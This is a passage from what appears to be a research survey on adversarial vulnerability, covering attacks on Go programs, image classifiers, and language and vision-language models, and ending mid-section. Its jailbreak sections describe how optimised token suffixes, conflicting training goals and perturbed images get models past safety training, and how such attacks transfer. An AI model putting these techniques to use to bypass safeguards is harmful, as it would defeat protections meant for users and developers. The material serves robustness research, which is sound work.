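Lan and colleagues traced part of the failure to the record of recent moves, which the network receives along with the board. When they averaged the network's suggestions over two orderings of those moves, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two. The opponent's last move is close to a non-robust feature, because it is probably a good guide to where to reply in ordinary games, but an attacker can mislead the network by making an irrelevant stone the latest move.

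Wang and colleagues object that the attack's altered record implies KataGo has just played a poor move, and that anyone who could dictate its moves could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues could not steer a real game into the positions they found. These problems make the attack less of a practical threat, but they do not change what it shows about the network.

### What takes the place of the perturbation budget?

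*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) calls simple winning strategies against AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows, "the equivalent of adversarial examples". The comparison is natural, but an adversarial policy has no original input to measure a change from, and the rules of the game limit it instead of a norm.

In games without a strict winner and loser, the rules alone do not limit an adversary enough. In a cooperative game, for example, it can make any partner fail by refusing to do its share. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that an ordinary adversary reduced every victim's score to zero this way in a coin-collecting game. The paper's method restricts the adversary to behaviour that would make sense with some partner. In a cooking game, this method found a real weakness in a victim, which assumed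 that both players would walk round each other clockwise. The restriction serves a similar purpose to a perturbation budget, because it excludes failures that no agent could avoid.

Go also lacks a true label that the attack must preserve. The usual standard is exploitability, which compares an agent's worst result with perfect play:

exploitability = max over opponents of [ opponent's win rate ] − win rate under perfect play

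If both players take each colour equally often and draws are impossible, perfect play by both sides gives each a win rate of 50%. An adversary that wins 97.3% of its games therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 47.3 percentage points. Exploitability and robust error are both worst cases over a set of attacks, but this similarity does not explain why the worst cases exist.

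Agents of similar strength can differ widely in how exploitable they are. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that card-game agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The paper tested each defence in only one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Rare positions and the limits of search

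Perturbed photographs almost never occur naturally, and large rings of stones almost never occur in KataGo's games against itself. But perturbing a photograph requires control over individual pixels, while anyone can form a ring with legal moves if KataGo's replies allow it. Image perturbations exploit non-robust features, which are common in the training data, whereas the cyclic attack exploits a situation the data hardly contain.

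A small experiment by Wang and colleagues complicates this contrast. They took positions containing a ring and broke the ring by recolouring or moving one stone, or by swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones. These changes left the state of every group and the best move unchanged and altered the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo's network nevertheless evaluated the original and altered boards very differently, which is a sensitivity-based error.

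During the attack, the network's failure looks more like an invariance-based error. After move 189, the ring can no longer escape and the correct evaluation of the game has reversed, but the network's prediction stays the same. The attack therefore combines both kinds of error, and both come from misjudging rings.

An image classifier answers immediately, whereas KataGo can look ahead and revise its first choice of move. Wang and colleagues took ten games KataGo had lost and reran its search from the last position in each where it could still have won. With a search of 1,600 visits, it chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a good move in eight. In five positions from games that KataGo lost to the adversary while using 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

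Search gives limited protection because it relies on the same network to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions. It corrects the mistake only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. The adversary also adapted to deeper search by dooming the ring earlier, an average of 6.4 moves before its capture against KataGo with 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves against KataGo with 10 million visits.

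### The case for a shared cause

The best argument for a shared cause is that both kinds of model fail on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Ordinary image training contains no adversarially perturbed images, and self-play in Go produces few rings of stones. Adding positions with rings to self-play stopped the original cyclic adversary, just as adversarial training stops many attacks on images.

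If narrow training contributes to exploitability, training against a wider range of opponents should reduce it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents from several such methods in a two-player combat game, including a league, in which agents train against a varied population of opponents. Almost all of these agents were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a newly trained opponent eventually beat each of them more than half the time. The single-player agent had not trained by self-play, so the comparison does not show how much of the weakness self-play causes.

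The cyclic attack works against Go programs from different developers, as image attacks work across networks, which also suggests a shared cause. But transfer could also come from a shared training method, and the other programs attacked were trained in largely the same way as KataGo.

Some of the Go weaknesses were specific to one network. The adversary that tricked KataGo into passing became so specialised that it won only about 22% of its games against an older KataGo network. Image classifiers likewise have some faults specific to one model and some weaknesses shared across models.

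### The case against

"Poor coverage" describes nearly any failure on an unfamiliar input, including ones that nobody would call adversarial. It would support a common cause only if it predicted which unfamiliar inputs cause failures, and those inputs differ between the two fields. Image networks fail under faint changes that most attacks find from gradients, whereas KataGo fails on one recognisable shape. A person can learn that shape, explain it to a beginner and use it to win, but nobody produces an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 by hand after studying a few examples.

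The defences also fail differently. An image network trained with PGD stays fairly accurate against new attacks within the perturbation budget used in training, but the hardened Go networks lost to slightly different rings even though their training had included many rings. Part of this difference arises because the budget limits the changes an image network must withstand, while Go has no comparable limit.

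Observation attacks on agents share a cause with image perturbations, and the meaningless stones of Lan and colleagues may share it too. The cyclic attack is better explained by a concept the network never learned properly, because seeding the training with examples of that concept changed the vulnerability, while replacing the architecture did not remove it. The falling blocker is harder to classify. It worked by manipulating the runner's observations, which resembles an image attack, but Gleave and colleagues could not say which features it manipulated.

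## Do attacks on text and multimodal models share a cause with image perturbations?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Developers first pretrain it on a huge body of text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets past this safety training. A vision-language model also accepts images, so researchers can attack the same model through text and through images and compare the results.

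### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change a token such as "cat" by replacing it with a different token. The gradient therefore only indicates which swaps might work, and the attacker has to test them one by one.

Text also has no natural perturbation budget. The number of changed words is the nearest equivalent of the ℓ0 norm, but adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. Researchers can choose a budget for photographs small enough to preserve almost every label, but even the smallest edit to a text may change its label.

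The failure is also often different. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that a jailbreak aims to bring out an ability that the developers have restricted, not to cause an error. The model's answer may be accurate, but the model should have refused to give it. One can still treat this as a classification error, where the model predicts "answer" while the true label stays "refuse", but the attacker may change the original request by any amount.

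Some attacks on text models cause ordinary errors. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers retrievers, which pick out documents for a search, and reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Swapped words and inserted passages mislead both much as they mislead models that write text. Retrievers aren't trained to follow safety rules, so a model can be vulnerable to altered text without safety training.

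### One language model, attacked through words and through pixels

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested whether two existing automated text attacks could make language models produce short toxic phrases. The attacks could choose up to 30 tokens of the user's message. When those tokens came after the user's question, the better attack succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, neither of which had safety training. It succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid harmful output.

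Either safety training had made Vicuna robust or the attacks were too weak. Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions to find out which. They searched by brute force for token sequences that made GPT-2 produce some very unlikely token, then tested whether the attacks could find such a sequence. The better attack solved 11.1% of the cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its low success rate on Vicuna is therefore poor evidence that the model is robust.

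They then attacked vision-language models with PGD, starting from random noise images, and succeeded every time. The average perturbation had an ℓ2 norm between 0.86 and 3.91, depending on the model. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, converts an image into vectors and feeds them to Vicuna, whose weights its developers left unchanged. So Vicuna, which had resisted nearly all the text attacks, failed every time the attacker controlled the pixels.

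This is good evidence that the language model responds badly to some inputs and that the text attacks failed to find them. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would find them. In the same year, Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find token sequences that also worked on commercial ones, although later work has questioned how widely they work.

An attacker who controls a whole image has far more choices than one who controls 30 tokens, so this comparison can't separate the effect of continuous input from the effect of controlling more input.

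### Why image attacks rarely transfer between vision-language models

If the image attacks exploited patterns in photographs that every model learns, they should transfer between models, as many attacks on classifiers do. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested this on more than 40 models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They searched for single images that make a model comply with many harmful requests, and had another language model rate how harmful and useful the answers were.

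Each image worked on the model it was optimized against within about 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. It did not work on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight but no others.

Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between near-copies of a model. Among models that started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data, an image computed on one raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. The effect weakened with further training. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, where an ordinary image scored about 30%. The researchers came close to the maximum score on a target only when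 they attacked eight near-copies of it.

These attacks resemble the model-specific examples that Nakkiran built for CIFAR-10, although Schaeffer and colleagues wanted theirs to transfer. One explanation they offer is that an image gives the attacker so many choices that the attack can easily settle on something that works only on the models used to build it. A 20-token sequence from a vocabulary of 160,000 allows about 10^104 possibilities, while a 512 × 512 pixel image allows about 10^1,900,000. But attackers of ImageNet classifiers also have vastly more choices than text attackers, and their untargeted attacks transfer well.

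The attacker's goal explains part of the contrast with classifiers. Making a model write particular harmful content is closer to a targeted attack than an untargeted one, and targeted attacks computed on one ImageNet classifier also rarely transferred. But computing them on four classifiers improved transfer, while computing attacks on eight vision-language models did not, so the goal doesn't explain the whole contrast.

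Gupta and colleagues suggest that a picture acts on a vision-language model more like a direct change to its internal representation than like ordinary input. They had found that such changes don't transfer between models. They computed text attacks on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. They also attacked the vectors that the language model receives after the projector, a small network that converts the image encoder's output. Those attacks transferred, which suggests that the models differ in the projector.

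Treating an image as a change to a model's internals is only an analogy, however. Gupta and colleagues' proof implies that different internals alone can't stop a pixel attack from transferring, so when one fails to transfer, the models must be responding differently to the attacked image. Different projectors may be the reason, but Gupta and colleagues tested only models with a separate image encoder and projector.

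Transfer also depends on the attack method. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the poor transfer to sharp spikes in the loss, which let a picture overfit the attacked model, and reports much better transfer with a smoother objective. This agrees with Crawford and colleagues' finding that model-specific examples lie in sharp regions. The failures to transfer therefore concern pictures found by an ordinary search, and other pictures may exploit weaknesses common to many models.

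### Directions that a layer nearly erases

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, looked for the weakness inside the layers. A layer's weight matrix W stretches its input along some directions and shrinks it along others. The singular value decomposition lists these directions v₁, v₂, … with their scaling factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and a component of the input along a direction with σ near zero almost disappears. For a set of vectors h entering a layer, they measured

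share = average over h of [ sum over j of (vⱼ · h)² / ‖h‖² ]

where j runs over the directions with the smallest scaling factors. The share is 1 if the layer erases nearly everything in its input.

One experiment had three models describe 100 ImageNet photographs, each perturbed by at most 0.002 to 0.005 per pixel value, about one brightness step. An existing attack that pushed the internal representations away from their original values also raised this share in some layers, though not in the attention layers. Adding the share to the attack's objective made the descriptions even worse, while targeting the most strongly amplified directions did much less damage.

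| Model | Layers whose smallest scaling factor is below 0.001 | Extra damage compared with the best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.9% | 7.9% to 19.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.7% | Up to 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12.2% | Up to 0.8% |

Damage here is the relative drop in a score that compares the meaning of the descriptions before and after the attack. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say Qwen's score drops so much because it has the highest proportion of nearly erased directions, but by their own count LLaVA's is higher. The last column also measures how much their attack improves on others, not how vulnerable each model is.

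They did not retrain a model without these directions, so the study shows one way attacks work but not whether blocking it would make the model robust. The question put to the models never changed, and the attacker only wanted a worse description, so the results are not evidence about text attacks or jailbreaks.

### What text attacks have in common

Text attacks transfer more readily. To study when they transfer, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 attempts on 20 open models. They compared two models' internals by finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts inside each model, then measuring how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. Rotating a model's internal coordinates does not change this measure.

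When two models were very similar, an attack's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well, but attacks also transferred strongly between some dissimilar pairs. Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. The two became more similar internally, and attacks developed on the imitator worked better on the original, even though the imitator had never seen the original's answers to harmful requests.

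Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training. Their intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but gaps in safety training could still be the cause, because two models that represent requests similarly would probably extend that training to the same inputs and miss the same ones.

*Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) describes the closest text counterpart to non-robust features. It reports that optimised token sequences may contain meaningful features and that features from harmless data sets can override safety training. People can recognise these features, such as a style of writing, unlike the faint textures in image perturbations. The paper mentions unrecognisable features only as a possibility.

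*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) comes closer to establishing a cause. Optimised sequences at the end of a request dominate the model's attention in the last few tokens before its reply, drawing it away from the request itself. Suppressing this effect weakened the attacks and barely reduced the model's usefulness.

### Failures that require a rule

Wei and colleagues propose two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

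Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried, including all 32 from a set based on the developers' own safety tests. In one experiment on competing objectives, they reversed the instructions that created the conflict, and the model then gave no restricted answers, which shows that the conflict matters for this attack. Because they could only send messages to the models, they couldn't test the more direct prediction that different training would remove the weakness.

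They expect larger models to have the same problem. Adding data and weights does not remove a conflict in the training objective, and a model whose abilities grow faster than its safety training will have more gaps in that training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually, and presents them as evidence for the second problem, mismatched generalisation.

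The two reasons may not be a complete explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes why safeguards fail as poorly understood, and *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) calls robustness to jailbreaks a problem with several mechanisms.

Studies have found at least two ways that pictures can stop a model from refusing a harmful request. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) tracked an internal signal that accompanies refusal in Qwen3-VL. The signal nearly vanished when the harmful object was removed from the picture, though the request was still about that object, so the model seems to have missed the harm. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) paired openly harmful text with a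 picture. The model's internal state moved away from refusal but did not come to resemble its state for harmless requests. The paper concludes that the model recognised the harm and answered anyway.

### Which explanations carry over

Of the proposed causes, model-specific faults extend best beyond image classifiers, at least for attacks that use pictures. They explain why a picture that defeats one vision-language model usually fails against another. The smoother attacks of 2026 suggest that, as with classifiers, the search method affects how many of these faults an attacker finds. The non-robust features explanation can also extend to text, because the shifted-label experiment doesn't need a norm. An experimenter could alter texts until a classifier changes its answer, relabel them with the new answer, and check whether a new classifier trained on them learns to label ordinary texts.

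Local linearity applies to the vectors that a language model receives, which an image can change by small amounts, but not to tokens. Boundary tilting and concentration of measure both concern the distance from an input to the nearest error, so they have no clear meaning for text until someone defines a distance that reflects what the text means. Work by Tramèr and colleagues on oracle-aligned distances suggests that defining one is as hard as understanding the text.

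Mismatched generalisation resembles KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, since in both cases training covered too few of the situations an opponent could create. Competing objectives can arise only in models trained both to help and to refuse, so they have no counterpart in an ordinary image classifier, which has no instructions to follow or rules that could conflict with them.

Researchers could test for a shared cause in a single vision-language model. They could suppress the attention effect behind the optimised token sequences, then attack the model through text and through images. If both attacks weakened, they would share at least that mechanism. If only the text attacks weakened, the image attacks would be producing the same harmful answer through another mechanism.

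## Could one property inside networks account for all of it?

Some researchers trace adversarial examples to superposition, the overlap that results when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Others trace them to the size of the region of image space that a network confidently assigns to each class. Any network that classifies photographs has both properties, whatever its design or training data, so either could underlie several of the explanations considered so far.

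### How a change to one concept moves another

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A network has to store three classes in a layer of two numbers, and it gives each class a direction:

class 1: (1, 0)  class 2: (0, 1)  class 3: (0.71, −0.71)

The layer multiplies each class's direction by the amount of evidence for that class in the input and adds up the results. A class's score is the sum's component along that class's direction. Suppose an input contains 0.3 of evidence for class 1, 0.5 for class 2 and none for class 3. The sum is (0.3, 0.5), so class 2 has the highest score and the network is right. If an attacker adds 0.15 of evidence for class 3, the sum becomes (0.41, 0.39) and the network answers class 1, even though class 2 still has the most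 evidence and the attacker did not change the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

If class 3 had the direction (0.71, 0.71), the same attack would raise the scores of classes 1 and 2 equally, so it would not affect the choice between them. The damage therefore depends on the angles between the directions as well as on how many directions the layer holds.

A network can learn to ignore low scores, which keeps the overlap harmless on ordinary inputs. Suppose fifty unrelated concepts each overlap a target concept by 0.1, and the network ignores any score below 0.2. One of these concepts at full strength adds only 0.1 to the target's score, so the network ignores it. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can activate all fifty to 0.14 each and raise the target's score to 0.7.

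*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adds a second condition to the definition of superposition. The directions must overlap, and each concept must still be recoverable from the layer to within a stated error. Superposition is therefore a useful form of compression, and a network without it would store fewer concepts.

### Changing the overlap in small networks

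Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on networks that squeeze 100 input values, each standing for a concept, through 20 units and then try to reproduce all 100. Such a network stores more concepts when each one appears more rarely. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each concept was present between 10% and 100% of the time, and measured

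concepts per dimension = (sum of the squared weights) / 20

This works because the network gives each concept it stores a direction of length about 1. Under ℓ2 attacks 10% as long as the average input, vulnerability rose with the number of concepts per dimension, but dipped where the networks stored concepts in opposite pairs. Opposite concepts interfere little because activating one pushes the other's output below zero, and the output unit sets negative values to zero.

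Gorton and Lewis then adversarially trained networks on the same kinds of data. This lowered both vulnerability and the number of concepts per dimension. Many of these networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement matters.

Making concepts rarer also changes the inputs under attack, so the first experiment varies more than superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect, since rarer concepts give an attack fewer active output units to work through. They also point out that the trend was the same when adversarial training changed superposition without changing the data.

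Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which they could recompute the true label after every attack. The input lists evidence for k classes, the label is the class with the most total evidence, and the network must pass all of it through m numbers. When m equaled k, the network stored the classes at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. With m = 2, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With m = 5, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty.

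In this task, superposition is enough to create vulnerability, and removing it removes the vulnerability. But a network with one number per class can also compute the correct answer exactly, by adding up the evidence for each class. Nobody knows of such a rule for photographs, so widening a layer might help an image classifier much less.

They also derived the ℓ2 perturbation that best moves an input from class j to class t:

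δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_j)

W is the weight matrix that turns the input into the m numbers, and w_t and w_j are the directions of the two classes. Each input value changes in proportion to how well its direction lines up with the difference between w_t and w_j. PGD found almost the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is nearly guaranteed because the network is linear and PGD follows its gradient.

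The results on transfer are more informative. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random weights on three versions of the task. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, each network learned a different arrangement of the classes, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When classes appeared in pairs, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes in a fixed cycle tended to appear together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

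So a single mechanism can produce both attacks that fool one network and attacks that fool every network trained on the same data. The arrangement is random in the first version of the task and determined by the data in the last. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations and the shared weaknesses that Ilyas and colleagues found could be opposite ends of this range.

To account for all adversarial vulnerability, superposition would also have to explain why a new network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from perturbed ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they did not test this. Repeating the shifted-label experiment on the artificial task would be a good test. When classes overlap more by chance, the attack uses more of its perturbation budget on unrelated classes, so a new network should learn less from the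 perturbed inputs.

### Cause or consequence of robustness?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training reduces superposition only as a side effect. Elimadi repeated the toy experiment with 30 strong concepts, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels, including two where ordinary training dropped nothing. On this account, the network stops using features that an attacker can reverse, so it has fewer concepts to store and needs less overlap.

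This would make reliance on non-robust features the deeper cause, but the design makes the result unsurprising. The network minimises squared error, and dropping a weak concept adds at most 0.04 to that error, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. Almost any pressure to store less would therefore remove the weak concepts first. The task also has no labels, so the weak concepts are non-robust features only by analogy, as Elimadi acknowledges.

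In full-size networks, no one knows the true list of concepts, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Gorton and Lewis did this for ResNet-18s that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet, with ℓ2 budgets of up to 5. For a given number of active directions, the autoencoders described the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. However, activity that varies along fewer directions would also be easier to describe, whether or not the concepts overlap.

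PGD images also activated an average of 351 directions in the network's last stage, compared with 126 for ordinary images. Superposition predicts this, since the attacker activates many unrelated concepts at once. Another possible explanation is that an autoencoder trained on ordinary images needs more directions to describe any unfamiliar input.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used autoencoders differently and got a conflicting result. They computed the share pᵢ of a layer's total activity that falls on each direction i, and from it

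effective concepts = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Three directions with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 count as 2.8 effective concepts. Dividing this count by the number of units in the layer gives the amount of superposition. After adversarial training, the count rose by up to 100% on two-class tasks. It fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, though the widest networks still gained concepts. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost concepts and later layers gained many.

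If adversarial training worked by removing superposition, the number of concepts in use should have fallen every time. Bereska and colleagues conclude that their findings contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. A weaker form of the hypothesis is still possible, because their measure counts the concepts in use and ignores the angles between them. A wide network could store more concepts and still arrange them so that they interfere less. In that case, the amount of superposition would no longer predict vulnerability, and researchers would have to measure the arrangement itself in a full-size network.

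### Reducing the overlap in an image classifier

Stevinson and colleagues came closest to controlling superposition in a realistic network. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, so that the ten classes had to share two to ten numbers. They measured overlap as the average absolute cosine between class directions. They then attacked the networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and measured the correlation between the effects those directions predicted and the actual effects on the eight classes that were neither the source nor the target.

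| Numbers in the narrow layer | Overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When classes overlap a lot, the overlap shapes the attack. An attack that changed a network's label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the directions. But cutting the overlap by four-fifths raised accuracy under attack by only about 2 points. Of the images a network classified correctly without an attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%.

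Stevinson and colleagues argue from the flat accuracy under attack that vulnerability does not come only from a lack of capacity. The same result also suggests that overlap between classes in the last layer is not the main cause in these networks, because attacks succeeded about as often without it. The experiment did not control overlap in earlier layers, which might still matter.

The overlap can also arise without a narrow layer. When weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, was raised from 0.1 to 2.0 in a transformer experiment, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in a 384-unit layer fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Tanay and Griffin found that a stronger weight penalty made linear classifiers more robust, so weight decay may reduce one weakness while increasing another. The transformer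 experiment measured only the pattern of the attacks, so it does not show that weight decay made the networks easier to fool.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be a major factor or even the primary cause, but say they cannot measure how much it contributes in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that it complements the other explanations. The transformer results fit their view better.

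### Classes that fill the space of images

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the network from outside, through the images it accepts. They put an image x in the perceptual manifold of a class c if the network gives c more than 90% probability:

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

To sample from this set, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of c until it passes 90%. They then find the main directions in which the samples vary, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and compute the participation ratio:

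dimension = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

This measure equals the number of directions if all of them vary equally. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For a standard ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. It was similarly high for CLIP, even with a caption of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network accepts as a "cat" exponentially many images that no person would.

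They use an ellipsoid to show why this could make a network vulnerable. If a d-dimensional ellipsoid lies at a random position in D-dimensional space, the average squared distance to it from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The squared difference between two random images averages 1/6 per value, and the ellipsoid cannot reduce that difference in the D − d directions in which it has no extent. The first term is therefore about 509 for d = 20 and only 2 for d = 3,060. The second term is the distance remaining within the ellipsoid's own directions when the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image.

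In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, four times the ℓ2 length of a perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255, the usual budget. The model explains why distance shrinks with dimension but not why attacks succeed within that budget.

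Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of its perceptual manifolds and the farther a random image lay from them. The manifolds of the most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the deer manifold had a dimension of only 80, and samples that started as noise ended up looking like deer. ImageNet networks showed a similar correlation.

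### What the dimension measures

No one has yet intervened on the dimension directly, so all the evidence on trained networks is correlational, and part of the correlation follows from how the samples are made. A tiny change to noise is enough to make a standard network label it "cat" with confidence, so the samples are almost the same as the noise they started from. A million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The figure of 3,060 therefore mostly reflects how easily small changes to noise fool the network, which is close to what the dimension is supposed to explain.

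The 90% threshold also affects standard and robust networks differently. Standard networks are often more than 95% confident on test images, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident on the images they get right. The set for a robust network therefore leaves out many real photographs, which may make its dimension look smaller.

A classifier can also be robust without low-dimensional classes. One network with 43% robust accuracy had dimensions between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, so it gained much of its robustness while most of its classes still spread widely through image space. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for black and white half-images is a more extreme case. Each of its classes covers everything on one side of a flat boundary in a 10,000-dimensional space, yet it has no adversarial examples on its own data. Low dimension may still be necessary for robustness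 on photographs.

A useful experiment would lower the dimension without adversarial training, for example by teaching a network not to label noise confidently. If photographs then became harder to attack, the dimension would look like a cause. If only noise became harder to attack, the correlation across the 18 networks would more likely come from adversarial training, which could change both the dimension and robustness.

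### Untrained networks, trees, changed labels and Go

Neither property explains every failure that researchers call adversarial. A linear function with random weights stores no overlapping concepts, but small attacks reverse its answers too. The perceptual manifold fits this case if one drops the 90% threshold, since each answer then covers about half the space and comes close to almost every input. But this only describes the vulnerability, which arises because the function's score is small relative to its gradient.

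Decision trees have no internal directions that could overlap. Each class in a tree occupies a set of boxes with as many dimensions as there are inputs. Chen and colleagues built robust trees by moving the boundaries of these boxes, which left the boxes' dimension the same.

Both proposals can help explain why networks miss small changes that alter the true label. A perceptual manifold that is too large can include a 5 drawn over a 3, as well as come too close to other digits. Superposition explains unwanted responses but does little to explain missing ones. But if adversarial training makes networks drop concepts, as in Elimadi's toy model, a network can no longer respond when one of those concepts changes. This would fit the finding that adversarially trained MNIST networks ignore changes to the true label more often than ordinary networks do. To test this explanation, researchers could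 look for concepts that disappear from a network during adversarial training and check whether it then ignores changes to exactly those concepts.

The attacks on Go programs fit a single-property explanation worst. KataGo does accept many positions that it should reject, since it predicts wins in games it is about to lose. But an opponent reaches those positions through legal moves, so their distance from ordinary positions does not limit the attack. Overlapping concepts could contribute if KataGo confused rings of stones with some other shape, and researchers could look for that inside its network.

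## Which explanations predicted results that were found later?

A result supports an explanation more strongly if researchers predicted it before anyone had measured it, because almost any explanation can be adjusted to fit a known result. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why attacks transfer between networks, but this is weak confirmation because Szegedy and colleagues had already reported the transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that a single gradient step would be enough to fool a network, and that claim could still have failed when others tested it. The older explanations have been open to refutation for much longer than superposition and oversized perceptual manifolds, which are recent proposals. Most of the evidence for these two comes from the papers that proposed them.

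The non-robust features explanation has predicted later results well. Sceptics reproduced its shifted-label result, and Nakkiran's later attack fell on the expected trend line. The label-noise explanation was right that random label errors make networks more vulnerable, but human labelling errors did little harm. Concentration of measure has predicted results on photographs badly. It implies that networks with equal test error are about equally vulnerable, but RobustBench lists a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% robust accuracy, and a robust network with 93.68% and 73.71%.

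### One gradient step or twenty

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from local linearity, the fast gradient sign method, changes every input value once by the full budget:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

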